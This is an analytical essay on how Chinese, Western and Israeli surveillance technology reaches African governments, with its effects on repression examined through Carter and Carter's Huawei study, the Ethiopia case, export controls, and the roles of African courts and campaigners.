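Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, political scientists at the University of Southern California, have tried to measure what happens after a government receives Huawei technology. Their working paper (Carter and Carter 2022), which has the same main title as their later article, covers 84 Huawei projects in 32 African countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects were worth nearly $400 million, and 81% of that went to autocracies. Cameroon and Chad each received more than all of Africa's democracies combined.

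They compared these transfers with expert ratings of four practices: blocking websites, shutting down the internet, monitoring social media and arresting people for political posts. Their basic model was:

repression this year = β × Huawei transfers last year + controls + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. β then gives the change in repression that follows a change in transfers. It was positive for all four practices in autocracies and close to zero in democracies.

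The reported size of the effect is hard to believe. According to the paper, a 50% increase in transfers moves a country about a quarter of the way from Senegal's level of website blocking to Angola's. The median Huawei transfer worldwide was only $1.2 million, so an extra $600,000 would often be enough to cause that shift.

The 2025 article by Carter and Carter covers 153 projects in 64 countries and uses a better method. For each country that received Huawei technology, they used data from countries that had not received it to predict how its ratings would have developed without the transfer. The effect is the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. These are their estimates for transfers of at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets:

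| Practice | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | 0.40 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.05) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.14) |
| Monitoring social media | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.14) |
| Arrests for political posts | 0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.18) |

In autocracies, the increases in blocking, shutdowns and monitoring equal roughly a fifth to a quarter of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the increase in arrests equals about a tenth. Carter and Carter suggest that autocrats have more reason to fear protest, and that courts, journalists and civil society stop many elected governments from misusing the same equipment.

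Carter and Carter conclude that Huawei technology has no clear or consistent effect in democracies. That is reasonable for shutdowns and arrests, where both estimates are negative. It is less convincing for social media monitoring, because the effect estimated for democracies is half the estimate for autocracies and too imprecise to rule out an equal effect. They also found that democracies with weaker checks on government were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media. Zambia under Lungu fits this pattern.

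The results only partly support the idea that China exports its model. Worldwide, Huawei technology went mainly to countries that were populous, poor or already receiving Chinese aid. Once Carter and Carter accounted for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive it. But they cite other research that found Chinese facial recognition goes disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest.

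Their study also can't establish that a Chinese supplier is worse than a Western one. They found that wider internet and telephone access didn't have the same effect as Huawei transfers, but a fair test of whether origin matters would compare Huawei with a Western or Israeli firm selling similar equipment to similar governments. Their data ends before Uganda's large camera contract and can't separate the effect of a surveillance system from that of computer training at a university.

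### Who sells and who pays

Recent evidence suggests that spyware and cameras have different leading suppliers. In the foreword to *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (Roberts and Mare, 2025), the surveillance scholar Jane Duncan writes that arms companies in the Global North overwhelmingly dominate the spyware industry, though Israel and China are becoming more prominent suppliers in Africa. She also recalls that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the United States and its allies spying on African trade negotiators and on political and business leaders.

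China is the leading supplier of surveillance cameras in Africa. In the March 2026 study of 11 African countries, researchers describe it as by far the largest supplier of AI surveillance to the continent's governments, according to Shinn. They found Chinese systems in all 11 countries, which is unsurprising because they set out to map Chinese surveillance.

Chinese loans help explain the lead. The study's editors write that the loans behind these projects "are conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services", as quoted in Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Carter and Carter write that Huawei's telecom equipment can be up to 30% cheaper than its competitors', partly because of Chinese state subsidies. A government short of money therefore has good reason to choose a Chinese firm even if it has no interest in China's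 political system.

Western banks have also financed Chinese surveillance technology. Uganda paid for its Huawei cameras with $16.3 million up front and a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank.

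## Who can restrain surveillance: exporters or African institutions?

Exporting countries can stop their companies from selling surveillance technology, and African courts, parliaments and campaigners can limit what governments do with it. Allen supports both approaches, but he gives African institutions the main responsibility because he thinks a determined government will always find a seller.

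This view rests on a theory of African agency, the capacity of African governments, firms and citizens to pursue their own aims when dealing with stronger foreign powers. In *New technology, old strategy*, Allen and La Lime (2024) argue that digital technology costs little, spreads quickly and is a weak means of coercion. Low prices let a poor government buy abilities that it couldn't develop itself. Because the technology spreads quickly, several companies soon sell similar products. And if a foreign power can't easily use a network to coerce its customer, the customer can accept the network and still make its own decisions. Allen and La Lime think these conditions strengthen two strategies that African elites have long used to limit foreign influence and pursue local political aims. One is acquiring their own capabilities, and the other is partner diversification, which means buying from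 several foreign suppliers so that none gains control.

The theory is about elites. A president who plays China off against France may protect his country's independence without necessarily benefiting the people he spies on.

### Ethiopia's many suppliers

Ethiopia is one of the article's two cases, along with the online campaigns supporting the Libyan warlord Khalifa Haftar. It fits the theory well because its government bought from China, Europe, Israel and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *They Know Everything We Do* (2014), which draws on interviews with more than 100 people in 11 countries, describes the main telecom deals. In 2003 the American company Cisco won a contract to build the core of a network linking government offices. In 2006 the state telecom company, now Ethio Telecom, made ZTE its sole equipment supplier under a three-year deal worth $1.6 billion. France Telecom,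 now Orange, managed the company for about two years from December 2010. In 2013 ZTE and Huawei jointly won another $1.6 billion contract to upgrade the network.

The 2006 deal relied on a single supplier, ZTE, instead of diversifying partners. The head of ZTE's Ethiopian subsidiary said that no other country had a national network from a single equipment supplier. Ethiopia had several partners overall, but they mostly supplied different parts of the system rather than competing to supply the same part.

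Ethio Telecom was the only operator, so the security services could get everyone's calls from one company. A former member of an Oromo opposition party told Human Rights Watch that after the arrest, officers had produced a full list of calls and played back a conversation with a brother. Ethiopian law required a court warrant for surveillance, but in practice the courts issued none. A shortage of skilled staff and distrust between government departments kept the surveillance smaller than many Ethiopians believed, but people still censored themselves.

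The Ethiopian government needed spyware to reach critics abroad. Citizen Lab's *Commercial Spyware* (2017) links Ethiopia to spyware from Britain's Gamma Group (the FinFisher product FinSpy), Italy's Hacking Team, and Cyberbit, a subsidiary of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. Attackers packaged Cyberbit's program with genuine copies of Adobe Flash Player, so victims might think they were installing an ordinary update. The targets lived in North America, Europe and elsewhere, and included a Citizen Lab researcher. In *Ethiopian Cyber Espionage with Israel-based Commercial Spyware*, Deibert (2017) describes the evidence against Ethiopia in the Cyberbit case as strong but circumstantial.

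Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, adds that after the 2005 election many Ethiopian elites looked to China for a more authoritarian model of development while working with the United States to get high-tech surveillance. All this fits the theory of African agency, because no foreign power controlled the whole system and the government got what it wanted from each partner. But having several suppliers made things worse for Ethiopian dissidents, since Chinese companies equipped the domestic network and European and Israeli companies supplied the tools to monitor them in exile.

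Ethiopia later opened its telecom market, awarding a major licence to a US-backed group led by Kenya's Safaricom. In July 2021, shortly after the award, Allen and Noëlle van der Waag-Cowling, a cyber specialist at South Africa's Stellenbosch University, presented this as Ethiopia diversifying its partners in Brookings' *How African states can tackle state-backed cyber threats*. The new operator might also make domestic surveillance harder, since Human Rights Watch had suggested in 2014 that the government would have to take extra legal steps to get records from private companies.

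There is reason to doubt that much would change. TechCentral's *Huawei eyes Ethiopia as telecoms industry opens up* (2020) reports that Huawei was already seeking more business from the opening of the market, and Safaricom had built Nairobi's police camera network with Huawei. Private operators also obey shutdown orders, partly because they could otherwise lose their licences, according to the Institute for Security Studies. It counts around 30 shutdowns in Ethiopia between 2016 and 2024.

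### Why governments want the technology

Jili also thinks that African governments shape these deals, but he looks more closely at what they want. *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?*, his report for DFRLab, a research lab at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, compares Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. Kenya mainly wanted to counter terrorism, while South Africa and Uganda cited crime. All three also wanted to close gaps in their digital infrastructure, and Chinese loans helped Kenya pay for it. In a chapter on Kenya and Ethiopia, Jili finds that Beijing works on the terms its hosts offer, but he warns that the outcome isn't neutral where privacy laws are weak.

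Jili is more cautious than Allen about the extent of African agency. In 2012, before the Huawei system, Kenya hired the Chinese company Nanjing Les Information Technology to install cameras in Nairobi for about $3.8 million. Kenya's auditor-general later found that the senior staff who went to China for training had not learned to operate the system. The control room's manual was in Chinese, and most cameras in the business district stopped working within months. Kenya could choose among suppliers before it signed the contract, but afterwards it depended on the contractor.

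Jili concludes from this research that the United States and Europe should concentrate on African demand. Warnings about Huawei do little to help an official worried about crime, so Jili wants Western governments to offer safer systems that African countries can afford and to help them protect personal data.

Chibuzo Achinivu, a political scientist at Vassar College, summarises his study of Nigeria in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Government Is Using Digital Technology to Repress Citizens*, published in October 2025. Like Jili, he thinks conflict and development needs drive demand. But ministers and senior civil servants he interviewed indicated that the government was copying online the repression it uses against street protests. They justified this as a way to control "lawlessness". After Nigeria banned Twitter in 2021, there were reports that the government had asked China to help build a Nigerian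 version of the Great Firewall, the system that filters the Chinese internet.

A safer or cheaper Western system won't make officials less repressive if they regard protest itself as a security problem. Jili's advice could still reduce dependence on China and get better privacy rules into a contract. Achinivu's remedies are broader. He wants international limits on sales, legal oversight, and an end to repression offline as well as online.

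### Partner diversification and foreign spying

Allen recommends partner diversification mainly as a defence against foreign powers. His best-known example is the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China built. In his 2024 article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, he writes that from 2012 the building's systems sent sensitive data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. The story became public in 2018, and China denied it. Allen and colleagues report that Algerian and Ethiopian experts replaced the servers and installed a video-conferencing system that did not rely on Chinese hardware. Japanese researchers later alerted the African Union to a second breach, in which China reportedly took footage from the building's security cameras.

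Allen and van der Waag-Cowling see this as evidence that local skills and a range of partners make spying harder, and they are partly right. African engineers found the first breach, Japanese researchers found the second, and other suppliers made it possible to replace the Chinese equipment. But the spying had gone on for years, and new servers did not protect the cameras. Allen also cites Chinese hacking of Kenyan ministries during a dispute over debt. A foreign state can break into a network it did not supply, so choosing suppliers carefully is only part of the defence.

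Having several suppliers helps most when one can take over from another, as when a ship's anchor cuts one undersea cable and traffic moves to a second. It helps less when each supplier provides a different part of the same system. A ministry with Chinese cameras, American software and a French network operator has three companies that might let a spy in.

In the same 2024 article, Allen tried to measure how dependent Africa is on any one country. He divided technology into a stack of five layers, from the applications that people use to the companies that connect them, and listed the top five providers in each. Nine of the 25 were American and six were Chinese:

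| Layer | United States | China | Europe | Africa | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating systems | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Consumer products | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Service providers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Allen concludes that no single country controls Africa's technology. He is probably right, but the count of 25 entries is a poor way to show it. Every entry has the same weight, so Huawei's HarmonyOS counts as much as Android, although American companies have more than 90% of the operating system market. The entries also represent fewer than 25 companies, since Google alone owns Chrome, YouTube, Google Calendar and Android.

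The infrastructure row is the most misleading because it covers only undersea cables, where China has one entry out of five. Allen himself reports that Chinese companies have built as much as three-quarters of Africa's 3G, 4G and 5G networks. The count also leaves out companies that sell spyware and police cameras, so readers can learn very little from it about digital repression.

Spyware can also expose the government that buys it to espionage. In December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO Group had access to data that Polish agencies collected with Pegasus (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company denies that it can see what its customers collect. If Tusk is right, an African security service that used Pegasus to watch its opponents may have given a foreign company access to the data it collected.

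Foreign espionage and domestic repression need different remedies. A government has its own reasons to keep foreign spies out of its ministries, and it can retaliate when it catches them. A month after the Pegasus revelations, Algeria broke off diplomatic relations with Morocco and gave spying as one of its reasons, as Allen and La Lime noted in their 2021 article for Brookings. A journalist whose own government hacks her phone cannot retaliate in this way. Partner diversification doesn't help her, and competition between suppliers might make her government's next surveillance system cheaper.

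### Can exporting countries stop the trade?

Steven Feldstein, an American scholar of digital repression, has called for "a binding and enforceable export controls regime". Under such a regime, countries would agree on which surveillance tools need an export licence and which buyers to refuse. In 2021, Allen and La Lime thought such a regime was unlikely. They preferred that each technologically advanced country ban its own companies from selling to governments that misuse the products.

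Allen and La Lime did not expect these bans to solve the problem either. African states place few restrictions on whom they do business with, and the two argue in their Brookings article that controls will probably fail as long as one capable country or company is willing to sell. The size of the spyware market supports their argument. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, maps 435 entities in 42 countries involved in the trade, though not all of them are sellers. A binding agreement looks no closer now. Feldstein (2025), in *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, writes that countries are pursuing technological advantage at the expense of international cooperation.

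Allen and La Lime show that bans won't end the trade, but not that bans would make no difference. Even an incomplete ban can be useful because spyware products differ greatly in quality, as Uganda found when FinFisher could not read WhatsApp messages. If the best companies refuse to sell, a government may have to pay more for a product that infects fewer phones.

A more serious difficulty is that exporting governments may not want to refuse licences, which would make a licensing system of little use. Citizen Lab says national export authorities apparently approved some sales to governments with known records of abuse. It suspects the authorities cared more about equipping intelligence partners and helping their own cybersecurity companies than about human rights.

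In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put two Israeli companies, NSO and Candiru, on a list of companies to which it will normally refuse exports, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). This makes it harder for NSO to buy American technology, but it doesn't forbid NSO to sell Pegasus to an African government. Allen and La Lime thought the listing might hamper the company without doing much about the wider trade.

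A government can also hire hackers instead of buying spyware. Starks (2026), in *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire*, reports that three US lawmakers from both parties asked the Treasury in September to sanction three hacker-for-hire groups in India over alleged attacks on American citizens and companies. The request does not itself impose sanctions.

Victims have had little success in American courts. In 2014 an American citizen born in Ethiopia, who used the pseudonym Kidane, sued the Ethiopian government after researchers found FinSpy on his computer. A court dismissed the case in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the decision the next year. A victim can sue a foreign state for this kind of harm only if the whole wrong took place in the United States. The judges held that this excludes cases in which the state formed its plan or did any of the programming abroad. Citizen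 Lab points out that this reading protects almost any government that hacks people in another country.

Companies could do more themselves. Human Rights Watch wants them to write permitted uses into their contracts, so that they can withdraw technical support if a customer breaks the terms. Unlike an export ban, this could restrain governments that already own a system. Kenya's trouble with its first cameras suggests that losing a contractor's support would cause a government problems. But the company has to be willing to lose the customer for this to work, and the government could look for another company to maintain the equipment.

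### African laws, courts and campaigners

Since Allen and La Lime don't expect exporters to stop the trade, they want African countries to strengthen their democratic institutions and oversee their security services better. Allen and colleagues say the police should not get personal data without due process or oversight from another branch of government. They also want laws to define terms such as "hate speech" and "cyber-terrorism", and the authorities to act against dissidents' posts only when these are clearly intended to provoke violence. That last rule would prevent Tanzania from punishing a blogger merely for insulting an official.

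In their 2022 article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, Allen and Kelly give three examples of progress. South Africa's government and civil society argued for years over laws on cybercrime and personal data, and the resulting laws were meant to define offences clearly. The Kenya ICT Action Network, a group of experts and activists, brings officials and critics together and has influenced Kenya's main cybersecurity laws. AfricTivistes, a network of bloggers, programmers and campaigners, worked with a South African consultancy to find vague passages in national laws and propose changes. All three efforts may have improved laws or proposals, but Allen and Kelly offer no evidence that surveillance or arrests fell as a result.

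The study of Huawei transfers gives this approach some support, since it found a clear rise in repression in autocracies but not in democracies. But the approach works best in the countries that need it least. Ethiopia, for example, already required warrants but had no independent court or parliament to enforce the rule. Allen and Kelly recognise that some leaders will reform only under pressure from civil society and from regional and international bodies.

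Electing a new president may not be enough either. Under President Edgar Lungu, Zambia passed a cybercrime law with definitions so vague that the authorities could apply it selectively. Hakainde Hichilema campaigned on repealing the law and defeated Lungu in 2021. But in 2025, under Hichilema, Zambia passed new legislation that gave the government more power over online content, data and networks, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Kenya passed a law with similar effects the same year, even though it has active campaigners. The institute thinks such laws are harder to challenge than a temporary shutdown because they make monitoring permanent and less visible.

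Zambia also let campaigners down in 2026. It had agreed to co-host RightsCon, Access Now's global conference on digital rights, but postponed it four days before the start. According to CIPESA, an African internet policy group, Zambian officials told Access Now that Chinese diplomats were pressing them over the planned attendance of Taiwanese activists. Access Now cancelled the conference. CIPESA connects such influence to African countries' economic dependence on China. If that is correct, buying technology from more suppliers would not have protected Zambia, because the pressure came through its wider economic relationship with China.

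Regional bodies have taken clearer positions but struggle to enforce them. In 2024 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, passed a resolution condemning internet shutdowns. The Institute for Security Studies calls it a landmark but says enforcement remains weak, and shutdowns in Africa reached a new high the next year. The African Union also adopted a common position in 2024 that treats unauthorised intrusion by another state as a violation, according to Luiss' *The Digital Scramble for Africa*. That position does not protect citizens from surveillance by their own governments.

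Secrecy makes all of this harder, because people can't challenge a contract they don't know exists. CIPESA says governments often buy and run surveillance systems with little transparency or oversight. It wants campaigners to press officials at public forums for studies of how imported technology affects human rights, and to issue joint statements so that no single organisation becomes an easy target. CIPESA also does some of the monitoring itself, and its *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 Report Launched at FIFAfrica26* (2026) describes its latest research, on how digital identity, payment and data-sharing systems affect rights in 11 African countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Zambia. The research is meant to improve the rules for these systems before governments come to depend on them.
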